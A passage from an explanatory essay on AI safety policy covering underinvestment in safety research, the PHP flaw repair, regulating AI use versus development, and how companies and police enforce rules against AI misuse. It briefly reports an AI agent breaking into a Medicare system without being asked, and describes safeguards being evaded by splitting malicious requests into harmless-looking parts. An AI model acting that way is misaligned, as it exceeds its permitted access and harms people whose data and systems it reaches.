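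(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of businesses and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five businesses and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, each business aims for roughly half as much safety again as the industry would choose.

However, more competition sometimes lowers total investment in safety training, because extra rivals reduce each business's profits and so leave less to gain from the training. Industry profit is also a low standard for comparison. Tsoy's broader measure, which includes what consumers get from the products, usually requires more safety, but it still leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers.

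The provider is more likely to spend too little. Its safety training makes every customer's chatbot safer, but it bargains with each customer separately and gets only part of the value it creates. Suppose that customers pay a fixed subscription, the provider and each customer have equal bargaining power, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the customers still do some safety training themselves, the provider does only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The customers would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they can't arrange this when each bargains alone, which is the same problem the five developers had with the $30 million method.

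Tsoy compares several remedies:

- Audits that require a minimum level of safety never reduce total investment in the model, and raise it if the minimum is high enough. If it is too high, businesses may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market.
- Fines make accidents more expensive, so they increase spending on safety and reduce profits.
- Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but someone has to fund them. A government could subsidise the provider and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

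The results are theoretical and use no data on what real companies spend. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, and covers only common, limited failures such as toxic or unqualified answers, not catastrophic risks. This exclusion matters because the incentive in the model comes from businesses losing money when their products fail, and it weakens once the possible harm exceeds what a company is worth.

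Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers catastrophes and concludes that the AI industry underinvests in safety research. The research has fixed, upfront costs, and much of its benefit spills over to competitors. A race for market share also skews research budgets. Developers share a reputation too, since one terrible accident could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power.

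Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic losses, ideally from one specialised insurer owned by the developers it covers. Such an insurer would have a reason to fund shared research. If it covered all five developers in the earlier example, and the $50 million benefit came from fewer claims, it would save the full $50 million and could pay the $30 million cost. In effect, the law would have created Olson's privileged group. But the insurer would still ignore harms for which its members were not liable.

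### Who repaired PHP?

Up to 70% of the world's websites may run on PHP, a free programming language. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The fixes were a public good in the strict sense, because anyone could copy them and no copy left less for others.

Private companies found the flaws. The PHP Foundation, a charity that pays people to maintain the language, had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had not worked out how an attacker could exploit it or how to fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). At the Foundation's request, the security company Calif began an audit with OpenAI's models on July 30 and found an exploitable flaw within two weeks. OpenAI funded the audit, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable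 PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found the flaws later in August.

The repair took two months. According to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which recounts TIME's reporting, about 15 people worked on it, including staff from Calif and Wiz, and Wiz's technology chief said the competing companies cooperated on trust, without contracts. Their employers bore much of the cost, as did the PHP Foundation, which had very little money. Its director, Elizabeth Barron, said in The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says* that she was the only full-time employee, with 14 mostly part-time contractors.

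The PHP Foundation (2026) received $730,534 in donations in 2025 and spent about $139,000 more than it received after fees. The security firm Censys counted about 119 million PHP installations in late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The donations equal about 0.6 cents per installation.

The donors are roughly the ones Olson would have predicted, while millions of other PHP users paid nothing. WP Tavern's *PHP Foundation Gains Momentum with $280K Estimated Annual Budget on Open Collective* reports that companies whose products depend on PHP set up the Foundation in 2021 after a leading contributor moved to other work, and that JetBrains, which makes programming tools, promised $100,000 a year. The PHP Foundation (2025) listed JetBrains among its top-tier sponsors, with Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com,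 and the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body.

These large donors kept PHP going but did not fund enough security work. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 17 security problems found in an audit that covered only the most critical code "due to budget constraints". In May 2026 a grant from Alpha-Omega, an industry-backed fund for open-source security, let the Foundation create one security post for six months.

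OpenAI's money filled part of the gap, but the company had its own reasons to spend it. It sells models that can help attackers as well as defenders, and it presented the discovery as evidence that defenders should use AI before criminals catch up. Calif's researcher said he had used only models and tools available to anyone, according to OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). A criminal could therefore have found the same flaws. To that extent, OpenAI was helping to reduce a risk that its own industry had increased. A company in that position may keep paying, but it can choose which software to audit and stop whenever it likes.

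AI also puts pressure on the maintainers' time, which is not a public good. Barron said the PHP project receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago, but its number of contributors has not grown nearly as much. Every false or trivial report takes hours that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw. For this reason, security engineers review findings before passing them on, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, an account of the programme that included the audit.

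The same fix was available on several different terms. Makers of Linux systems received it early, on condition of secrecy, but the details leaked two days before the planned release. The maintainers then published it for everyone, including source code for some versions they no longer supported. Commercial vendors sold extended support that covered much older versions. According to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, blocked the known attacks for all its customers, even those on free plans. Its filter did not protect other websites.

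Many users did not install the repair after it was released. Censys first estimated that 45.7 million installations were vulnerable, and that number had fallen only to about 29 million when Tom's Hardware reported on it. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, explained in Khaleej Times' *Tech debt coming due* (2026) that organisations keep old software because its risks do not appear in their accounts. Some of those risks fall on customers whose data the software holds. A legal duty to install critical repairs might solve this problem, but more money for the PHP Foundation would not.

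About three weeks after the release, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Lee, in *PHP vulnerabilities*, called the episode the defenders' most significant victory so far in the age of AI. Some of ITPro's experts thought the danger had been exaggerated, because the attack was hard to carry out on a live website. Both could be right. Nobody can say how many break-ins the repair prevented, which makes Samuelson's rule hard to apply, because it requires an estimate of that benefit.

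### Coase's lighthouse

People who want government money often call their project a public good, and the term has always had a political use. Desmarais-Tremblay argues that Musgrave already believed the state should provide many services and looked for a justification that American economists of the mid-twentieth century would accept. His motive does not make the definition wrong, but it is a reason to check whether a project meets it. Buchanan called the definition "highly restrictive" in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*.

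Even if a task is a public good, that does not show that government must do it. Rothbard pointed out that private performers sell concerts, although a concert is no more a material object than defence is. The best-known challenge came from the economist Ronald Coase. Economists had long used the lighthouse as an example of something only government could supply, since a captain can see the light whether or not he has paid for it. In *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974), Coase found that private owners had built and run many English lighthouses since the seventeenth century. In 1820 they ran nearly half of those in England and Wales. Ships coming into port paid the owners a toll.

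Critics replied that this was hardly a free market. David Van Zandt's *The Lessons of the Lighthouse* (1993) stressed how much the owners depended on the state, which granted the right to build, fixed the tolls and made ships pay. Elodie Bertrand made a similar case in *The Coasean Analysis of Lighthouse Financing* (2006). Coase had acknowledged that the government established and enforced the owners' rights, so the dispute is partly about what counts as private.

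Samuelson also objected to tolls because serving one more ship costs a lighthouse nothing, so a toll that keeps even one ship away is wasteful. The same applies to safety research. If a developer charged $5 million for a new safety method, a small company that would gain only $2 million from it would not buy it, even though letting that company use it would cost almost nothing. This is a good argument for paying for research collectively and giving the results away, but it does not require government employees to do the research.

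Anyone requesting public money should therefore identify the good, the people who would benefit without paying, and why developers, insurers or large users will not pay for enough of it. Maintaining PHP easily passes this test, while a travel agency's chatbot does not. Some spending needs a different justification. Musgrave used the term "merit wants" for needs, such as school lunches, that he thought too important to leave to the market even though sellers could charge for them. Someone who wants the state to give disabled people safe AI tools should argue for it on those grounds.

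The lighthouse tolls worked because ships had to come into port, where an agent could demand payment. Frontier developers are also few and easy to find, so a government could charge them for shared safety research and hire universities or companies to carry it out. Collecting from the owners of millions of PHP websites would be much harder, so general taxation is a more practical way to pay for protecting groups like them.

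## Should the law act against harmful users, developers or both?

Public funding for software repairs, such as fixes to PHP, cannot stop people from committing fraud. If they use an AI model to do so, the state can act against them, impose duties on the model's developer, or do both. Nozick never settled how far the law may restrict people whose work helps criminals, and American lawmakers now face that question about AI. They usually describe it as a choice between regulating the use of AI and regulating its development.

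### The case for regulating use

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, has argued more persistently than almost anyone for regulating the use of AI. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, its head of AI policy, Perault (2025), points out that no single law governs how companies build computers, though courts punish people who commit crimes with them. Legislators do not respond to a hammer attack with rules for making hammers. The engineers who wrote the protocols behind websites and email had no regulatory obligations, but people who broke the law online were still liable.

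Most harmful uses of AI are already crimes or civil wrongs. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether a person or a model writes the letter. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that every state already has general laws it can use against such harms. He cited the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which announced in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would to anything else.

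A rule about development is a less direct way to prevent a crime than prosecution. To reduce fraud, the state can prosecute fraudsters, or it can ask for a written risk assessment from everyone who builds a tool that might help a fraudster. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* calls the assessment a "bank shot". The assessment also costs a start-up proportionally more than a large company with a legal department. a16z makes money when start-ups do well, but small companies do find paperwork harder to afford.

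The most serious argument against making developers liable is that it would hurt honest users. A model that can write a persuasive letter for a charity can also write one for a swindler, and a developer that must pay for every swindle will refuse many harmless requests. a16z would therefore have courts presume that the person who prompted an illegal output is liable, unless the victim shows that the developer was clearly responsible, for example because it designed the product for wrongdoing. The firm grants that there is an appealing argument for holding developers liable instead. Lawyers and economists often say that liability should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, and for AI this seems to be the developer, since a user cannot change how a model works.

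Rules about models also go out of date. Many proposals apply to any model above some technical threshold, such as a set amount of computing used to train it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a threshold that covers only the leading companies today will soon cover much smaller ones. Thresholds can also miss frontier models. Many existing ones would not have covered "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main training run, even though these models were plainly at the frontier when they appeared. In a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, one of the firm's speakers concluded that lawmakers can specify only the uses of AI, because every definition of the technology has become outdated.

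The same problem has arisen before. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, 2026).

In March 2026 the American government adopted much of this position. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. States could still enforce their general laws. The framework opposed creating a federal rulemaking body for AI, but asked Congress to strengthen efforts against AI-enabled scams aimed at old people and other vulnerable groups. In *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, Kraus (2026) thought California's requirement that developers publish safety frameworks was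 a likely target.

### What would deter a fraudster?

A policy of punishing users works only if punishment deters them or takes them out of circulation. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard condition for deterrence in 1968. Someone who weighs the gains from a crime against the risks will stay honest if

p × F ≥ G

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty expressed in money, and G is the gain. Nozick's calculation about the thief was a more detailed version of this.

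Suppose a gang uses an AI model to commit 10,000 frauds of $500 each, with a 1% chance of being caught for each one. To deter the gang, the penalty for each fraud detected would have to be at least $500 ÷ 0.01, or $50,000. On average the police would catch it for 100 of the frauds, so the fines would total $5 million, as much as the gang stole. A gang that has spent the money or hidden it abroad will not be able to pay.

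The state could hire more detectives. If they raised the chance of capture to 10%, a penalty of $5,000 would be enough. The state could instead imprison offenders. Shavell (2003) argues in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* that the state should normally use fines first, because a fine only moves money from one person to another, while a prison uses up staff and buildings. Prison becomes worth its cost once an offender has no assets left to take. But the police must first arrest him, which they often cannot do if he is in another country.

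The 1% figure understates the gang's risk in one respect. If the risks were independent and a single arrest exposed the whole scheme, a gang that committed 10,000 frauds would almost certainly be caught. Automated frauds may also be similar enough for investigators to connect them, so AI could make some criminals easier to find. But committing more frauds adds little risk for a gang that operates from a country whose police ignore it.

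Now suppose the developer could spend $100,000 on a safeguard that would stop 80% of the frauds. It would prevent 8,000 of them and save the victims $4 million. The safeguard would be worth its cost even if it stopped only 200.

This calculation leaves out a16z's honest users. If a million of them used the model and the safeguard cost each more than $3.90 worth of useful help, it would do more harm than good. The gang might also switch to another model. If honest users lost nothing, the safeguard would still pay for itself if it prevented one in forty of the frauds it blocked and the rest happened elsewhere. Justifying a safeguard therefore requires estimating how many crimes it actually prevents and how many legitimate requests it refuses. The safeguard does not need to bring the risk close to zero, which is the standard a16z has in mind when it warns of useless products.

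The police would still be needed with the safeguard in place, because the gang would still commit 2,000 frauds. But the victims pay the developer nothing, so if the law excused the developer from all responsibility for its customers' crimes, it would have little financial reason to spend the $100,000 on the safeguard.

### Lawsuits or rules?

The law could give the developer a reason to install the safeguard by letting victims sue after they lose money, or by having a regulator require the safeguard in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine which works better.

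| Factor | Lawsuits work better if | Rules in advance work better if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company understands the risk better than officials do | Officials understand it better |
| Ability to pay | The company could pay for the harm | The harm could exceed what the company owns |
| Escape from suit | Victims know whom to sue and have reason to | Victims cannot trace the harm or have lost too little to sue |
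| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts hear few cases | Checking compliance is cheap |

Shavell concluded that society is broadly right to control ordinary accidents through lawsuits and major dangers to health and the environment through direct rules.

For the invented fraud, the factors conflict. Lawsuits are favoured because the developer knows far more than any official about how its model behaves and which safeguards would spoil it, and because a large developer could easily pay $5 million. But a victim is unlikely to hire a lawyer over a $500 loss, and may never find out which model wrote the letter. LawAI warns that a system built on lawsuits may regularly undercompensate people whose losses are individually small but large in total. A state attorney general could sue on behalf of all the victims, but only with evidence of which model the gang used. Records like those Mill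 wanted poison sellers to keep would help provide that evidence.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell's companion article of the same year, finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulation alone gets the level of care wrong because the regulator knows too little about each company's risks. Liability alone produces too little care because companies may not be sued or may be unable to pay damages. When a country uses both, a minimum standard binds companies that expect never to be sued, and the threat of lawsuits gives a company with an unusually risky product a reason to go beyond the minimum.

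The law can also act at different times, as Shavell discussed in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) and developed further in the 2003 chapter. It can prevent an act, for example by fencing a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, as when a city fines a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can act only after harm has occurred.

Waiting makes sense when officials cannot tell dangerous acts from harmless ones. Shavell suggests that if the police do not know whether a man with a gun will threaten anybody, it may be best to let people carry guns and punish those who brandish them. This is a good argument for regulating the use of AI, since almost everybody who asks a model for a persuasive letter has an innocent reason. Prevention can also be too expensive. No country would pay to put a police officer in every car, even though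 it would stop most bad driving.

Acting before harm occurs makes sense when an offender could never pay for the harm. Shavell imagines an act that benefits the person who does it by 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, which exceeds the benefit, so he ought not to do it. If the law waits for harm, he will be deterred only if he has at least 500 to lose, because 10% of 500 is 50. If the law fines him 100 for the act itself, he will be deterred if he has at least 50 to lose. A penalty for failing to take a precaution can therefore deter a company that the threat of a lawsuit would not.

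### Ball's objections to relying on use

Ball is sympathetic to much of the case against regulating models. He had two objections to relying on rules about use instead.

One objection to regulating the use of AI is that many such rules require paperwork before anyone has done harm. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, required businesses that use AI for important decisions to assess its effects and manage its risks, and the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to assess AI's effect on fundamental rights. Such rules can burden companies throughout the economy, most of which did not build the model and could not change it. Ball thought that existing liability already gave these businesses a reason to be careful, and that regulators should write objective, measurable standards instead. a16z also opposes compulsory assessments, so this objection applies more to laws passed in the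 name of regulating use than to the policy the firm recommends.

The other objection applies directly to a16z. Ball imagined AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each one, while the agents' developer might have no duty to do anything. He called it "fundamentally unjust" to leave the entire burden to government action after the fact, and so to taxpayers. a16z accepts that its policy needs well-funded enforcers, and warns that weak enforcement will tempt politicians to regulate development instead. But more money for prosecutors would increase the taxpayers' share of the cost, which is what Ball objected to. The hypothetical safeguard would cost $100,000, and investigating 8,000 frauds would probably cost much more.

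Ball wanted enforcement after the fact to remain the main way of policing crimes committed with AI. He thought developers should bear some of the cost of the harm their products make possible. But he doubted that ordinary lawsuits were the way to do this, and proposed a system of private oversight instead.

He also proposed regulating companies rather than models, to keep the rules from going out of date. A company remains the same legal person when it changes its training methods, and a regulator can examine its security, its internal use of AI and its general approach to risk. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 partly followed this approach. It would cover developers that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Congress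 would still need to define a powerful model, but the law would not cover a small company merely because computing had become cheaper.

Rules aimed only at the businesses that build on an AI model may also make products less safe. An article in Fast Company Middle East, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, describes a mathematical model that its author built with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari. As in Tsoy's model, a developer supplies the AI, another company adapts it, and both spend on safety. If the law sets a low minimum standard for the second company alone, the developer may cut its own spending by more than the second company adds, leaving the product less safe than it would be with no rule. Well-chosen standards for both can make the product safer and sometimes leave both companies better off, because each can count on the other to do its part.

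This result is theoretical, and it holds for safety standards no higher than what the companies would have reached without regulation. It also concerns law-abiding businesses, so it is not an argument against prosecuting criminals. But it suggests that a legislature wanting safe AI products should not put all the duties on the companies nearest the customer.

The law should deal with ordinary fraud mainly by prosecuting offenders, because they intend harm, fraud is already illegal, and each loss is limited. A modest duty on developers, such as keeping records and adopting safeguards that clearly prevent more harm than they cause, would make prosecution manageable.

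### When punishment comes too late

A person who wants to release a deadly virus may expect to die, or may not care what happens to him. No value of F in Becker's condition is then high enough to deter him. Regulating use can still allow the police to arrest him before anyone dies, since attempting or conspiring to commit mass murder is a crime. But they have to know what he is doing. If he is working alone with an AI model, the developer may be the only other party able to notice.

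Lawsuits against the developer would not be enough either. In another invented example, a company can save $20 million by skipping a precaution, but skipping it creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so the company should take the precaution. The threat of a lawsuit would persuade it only if it had at least $2 trillion to lose. A $100 million fine for skipping the precaution would deter even a company with only $20 million, if the company were certain to be fined. The fine has to be close to certain, so somebody must check whether the company took the precaution.

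The House draft follows this logic. It would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. Under the draft, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion, through means such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Auditors would check compliance every six months, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, even if nobody was hurt. States would keep the power to regulate how people use AI.

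Winter and Bullock use nuclear weapons as an example of where the argument for relying on existing law fails. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy atomic bombs as long as the state punishes those who set them off. But Winter and Bullock also doubt that governments could have written sensible rules for nuclear weapons before anyone was building them. They advise spending heavily on the government's ability to understand AI, and holding back on detailed rules until it is clear what the rules should require.

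Most prominent advocates of regulating use make an exception here. Thierer would have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and would give it more money and authority if needed. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office test whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or evade human control. The White House wanted national security agencies to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers. None of these proposals clearly includes a power to stop a release, so they don't settle what should happen if a model fails a test.

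In practice, the American government has already put the burden on a developer before any user was convicted of anything. In June 2026, three months after it published its framework, it required Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, on grounds of national security and cybersecurity. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East.

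Punishing users also fails if no user is guilty. In the Medicare breach, nobody had asked OpenAI's agent to break in. Presuming that the user is liable makes little sense when the user gave an innocent instruction, and criminal law usually requires intent. A 2025 California law described by Kraus deals with part of this problem. It prevents defendants in civil cases, including developers, from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Some dangers may involve no outside user, and only rules about development can cover those. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

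### When the developer has lost control

Open weights weaken the case for duties on developers in one way and strengthen it in another. Ball notes that malicious users can remove the safeguards from their copies, often with very little computing power. The developer usually cannot watch those copies either, so a duty to monitor customers or block fraud would be impossible to fulfil after release and would in practice prohibit open weights. This is one of a16z's main reasons for presuming that users are liable.

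The firm is probably right about ordinary fraud. Open models let small companies, researchers and people with private data use AI on their own terms, and banning them to prevent $500 swindles would hurt honest users a lot. The gang could also use a foreign model. A few weeks after the restrictions on Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. An American rule could not recall those copies. The police and the banks that move the stolen money would have to deal with the gang whatever American developers did.

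A model that could help an amateur build a weapon capable of killing thousands is different, because its developer can't prevent the harm once its weights are published. If the government waits until someone misuses the model, no company will be able to fix it, and the offender may be dead. The government would therefore have to test the model before release and be able to forbid publication of the weights. In April 2025 Ball thought that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably still outweighed the added risks, but he warned that this could change with the next generation. Because the balance depends on what each new model can do, the law would need to require a new judgement before each release. The government could enforce that judgement only against developers within its reach, which is a serious limit when a capable open model can come from another country.

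## Who enforces the rules against AI misuse in practice?

In 2026, after a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI investigated a group in Cambodia that was using ChatGPT to run scams. The group offered fake investments, gambling and romances, and posed as police, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026). Its members used ChatGPT to invent people, translate messages to their targets and do office work, such as recording what the group's workers owed. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed its findings to the authorities, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

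By then, private companies had made the rule, detected the breach and imposed a penalty. They cannot send anyone to prison or force a bank to return the money, so a case that goes beyond company penalties needs the state. The table shows each stage of a typical case.

| Stage | Who acts | Under what duty | With what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | The developer, through its model | Mostly the developer's own policy | One conversation |
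| Noticing a pattern | The developer's investigators | Mostly the developer's own policy | Account records and tips from other companies |
| Closing the account | The developer | Its contract with the user | The same records |
| Telling the authorities | The developer | A legal duty for child abuse images; otherwise usually a choice | Whatever the developer passes on |
| Investigating | Police and regulators | Public law | Company records, bank records, seized devices and victims |
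| Prosecuting or suing | Prosecutors, attorneys general and victims | Public law for officials; victims choose | Evidence that a court will accept |

Refusing a request can stop a crime before anyone is harmed, but refusals depend mostly on the contents of a single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in Iran who was building software to spy on people there. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when each request looked harmless by itself.

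Investigators can look across many conversations and accounts, but they usually see only part of a crime. Criminals combine AI with websites and social media, and sometimes use several AI models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI could read the scammers' drafts but could not verify how much money their victims had lost. The scammers' own messages suggested that they had contacted hundreds of targets and taken thousands of dollars from some of them.

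An AI company can close an account much faster than a court can hold a trial, and with much less proof, but the penalty is also much weaker. In one case Anthropic described, banning the customer would have punished a victim, because criminals had stolen the customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The police have to prove who used an account and what that person intended. This is especially hard in Cambodia, where criminal groups have trapped people in scam compounds and forced them to work. Some of the ChatGPT conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI could reasonably close all the accounts without knowing who was there by choice, but a court could not reasonably imprison the people who used them without knowing this.

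Sometimes the state itself is behind the misuse. Anthropic found that a subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, had used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system covered about 25 million SIM cards, and its designer had removed a step that required a warrant. Malian police were very unlikely to investigate. Anthropic closed the account, but this did not stop the finished system, which ran on local models. Only Anthropic was in a position to enforce any rules, and it acted too late to protect the people being watched.

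### Eleven million closed accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and the company reversed 42,000, or about 11% of those appealed.

These figures are not a count of criminals, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or using Claude from a country it does not serve, and one person can open many accounts. Anthropic attributed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to one effort by the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or a few large networks of fake accounts. The appeals are also a poor measure of mistaken bans, since many people with a good case may not appeal and many who broke the rules may appeal anyway.

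The companies' case studies are more informative about what misuse looks like. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm, including fraud, hacking, surveillance and the misuse of biology, but the company chose the most notable cases and warns that they are not typical. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to analyse.

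OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its October 2026 report describes an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The operation's batches of political comments attracted little attention, and its internal reports seem to have exaggerated its success. The number of networks disrupted therefore doesn't measure how much harm they did.

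Google's reports show how quickly AI misuse is changing. In September 2026, its researchers had not yet seen attackers run fully autonomous operations against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a system that found and exploited software flaws without human direction. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* describes this as the first such case Google's researchers had identified. Google has a commercial interest in the subject, since it introduced a new AI security product in response, but it also had to revise its own more reassuring finding from two months earlier.

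Prosecution is a poor way to stop an attack in progress because it is too slow. In one case handled by Google's investigators, an attacker used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. Few courts could authorise a search in another country in that time. If the attacker is using an AI company's model, that company can disable the account at once. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* notes that attackers are reselling unauthorised access to powerful models, so the name on an account may not identify the attacker.

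### How often does the state take over?

Nobody has a good count of prosecutions for AI misuse. Court statistics generally record the offence but not the tool used, so they don't show which fraud convictions involved AI.

Government requests for company records give a rough idea of how often investigators turn to a developer. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two requests for the content of users' conversations, 20 for other data, and no emergency requests. That is one request for every 66,000 accounts it banned in the same period. These figures exclude national security orders, which Anthropic reports separately and only as a range. Police can also get conversations from a suspect's own computer, and most of the banned users may have committed no crime. Still, 22 requests in six months is very few for a company whose investigators were finding spies and extortionists.

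Police forces were short of investigators before AI made fraud cheaper to commit. In 2022 the House of Commons Justice Committee found that fraud made up about 40% of crime in England and Wales but received about 2% of police funding. Referring more suspects to an understaffed force achieves little unless it can also hire people to pursue them. A developer's evidence could reduce the work by showing that thousands of messages came from one group, but an officer still has to trace the money and find the group's members.

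### Laws against particular kinds of misuse

Fraud and hacking were crimes before chatbots existed, and legislatures have mostly left those laws unchanged. They have written new laws where AI made a harm much easier to cause or where old definitions did not clearly cover it.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic images made with AI. An offender can get up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 19, 2026, websites that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can take action against those that do not.

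A prosecutor needs to identify the person who published the image, but the victim can demand its removal without knowing who that was. This division is sensible because the harm grows with every hour the image stays online. The 48-hour deadline also creates a risk of censorship. Civil liberties groups warned before the Act passed that sites would have good reason to remove anything they were unsure about. The Act does not directly address the developer whose model made the image.

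The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, set a maximum sentence of five years for possessing, making or supplying an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. Nozick left open whether the state may ban acts whose only purpose is to help wrongdoers, and this is about the clearest case for saying it may. The offence covers only specially designed tools, so it doesn't apply to a general image generator, which has many innocent uses, even if someone could misuse it for the same purpose.

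Such laws can also hinder prevention. A tester who checks whether an ordinary model will produce abuse images may break the law if it does. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers do this work without committing a crime.

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned practices such as harmful manipulation, scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce these bans, while the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The fines suit companies with offices and accounts in Europe but have little effect on a gang in a Cambodian compound, which the police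 must pursue under ordinary fraud law.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to report

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school and took her own life, according to DW. She also injured about 25 people.

In June 2025, eight months before a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI banned the suspect's ChatGPT account after its systems flagged it for possible violence. She had described scenarios involving guns over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*. Some urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but OpenAI decided not to.

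At the time, OpenAI referred users to the police only if their activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it did not think the Tumbler Ridge shooter's activity did. The company also wanted to avoid reporting too many people, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Like OpenAI, the gaming platform Roblox had banned the shooter from its service, over a game that encouraged virtual shooting sprees.

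She evaded the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police published her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. The company contacted the police after the attack. But it did not mention its concerns about her at a prearranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting, the British Columbia government told Seek Your Sounds. OpenAI asked the province for a police contact the day after the meeting.

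Nobody can know whether a call in June 2025 would have saved anyone, but OpenAI was wrong to require that the danger be imminent before calling the police. Police have almost no time to stop a threat that will be carried out within hours, but if it is months away they have a chance to visit, assess the person and check for guns. The requirement therefore excluded many of the cases in which a warning could help most. The employees who wanted to call the police had seen enough to think the danger might be real.

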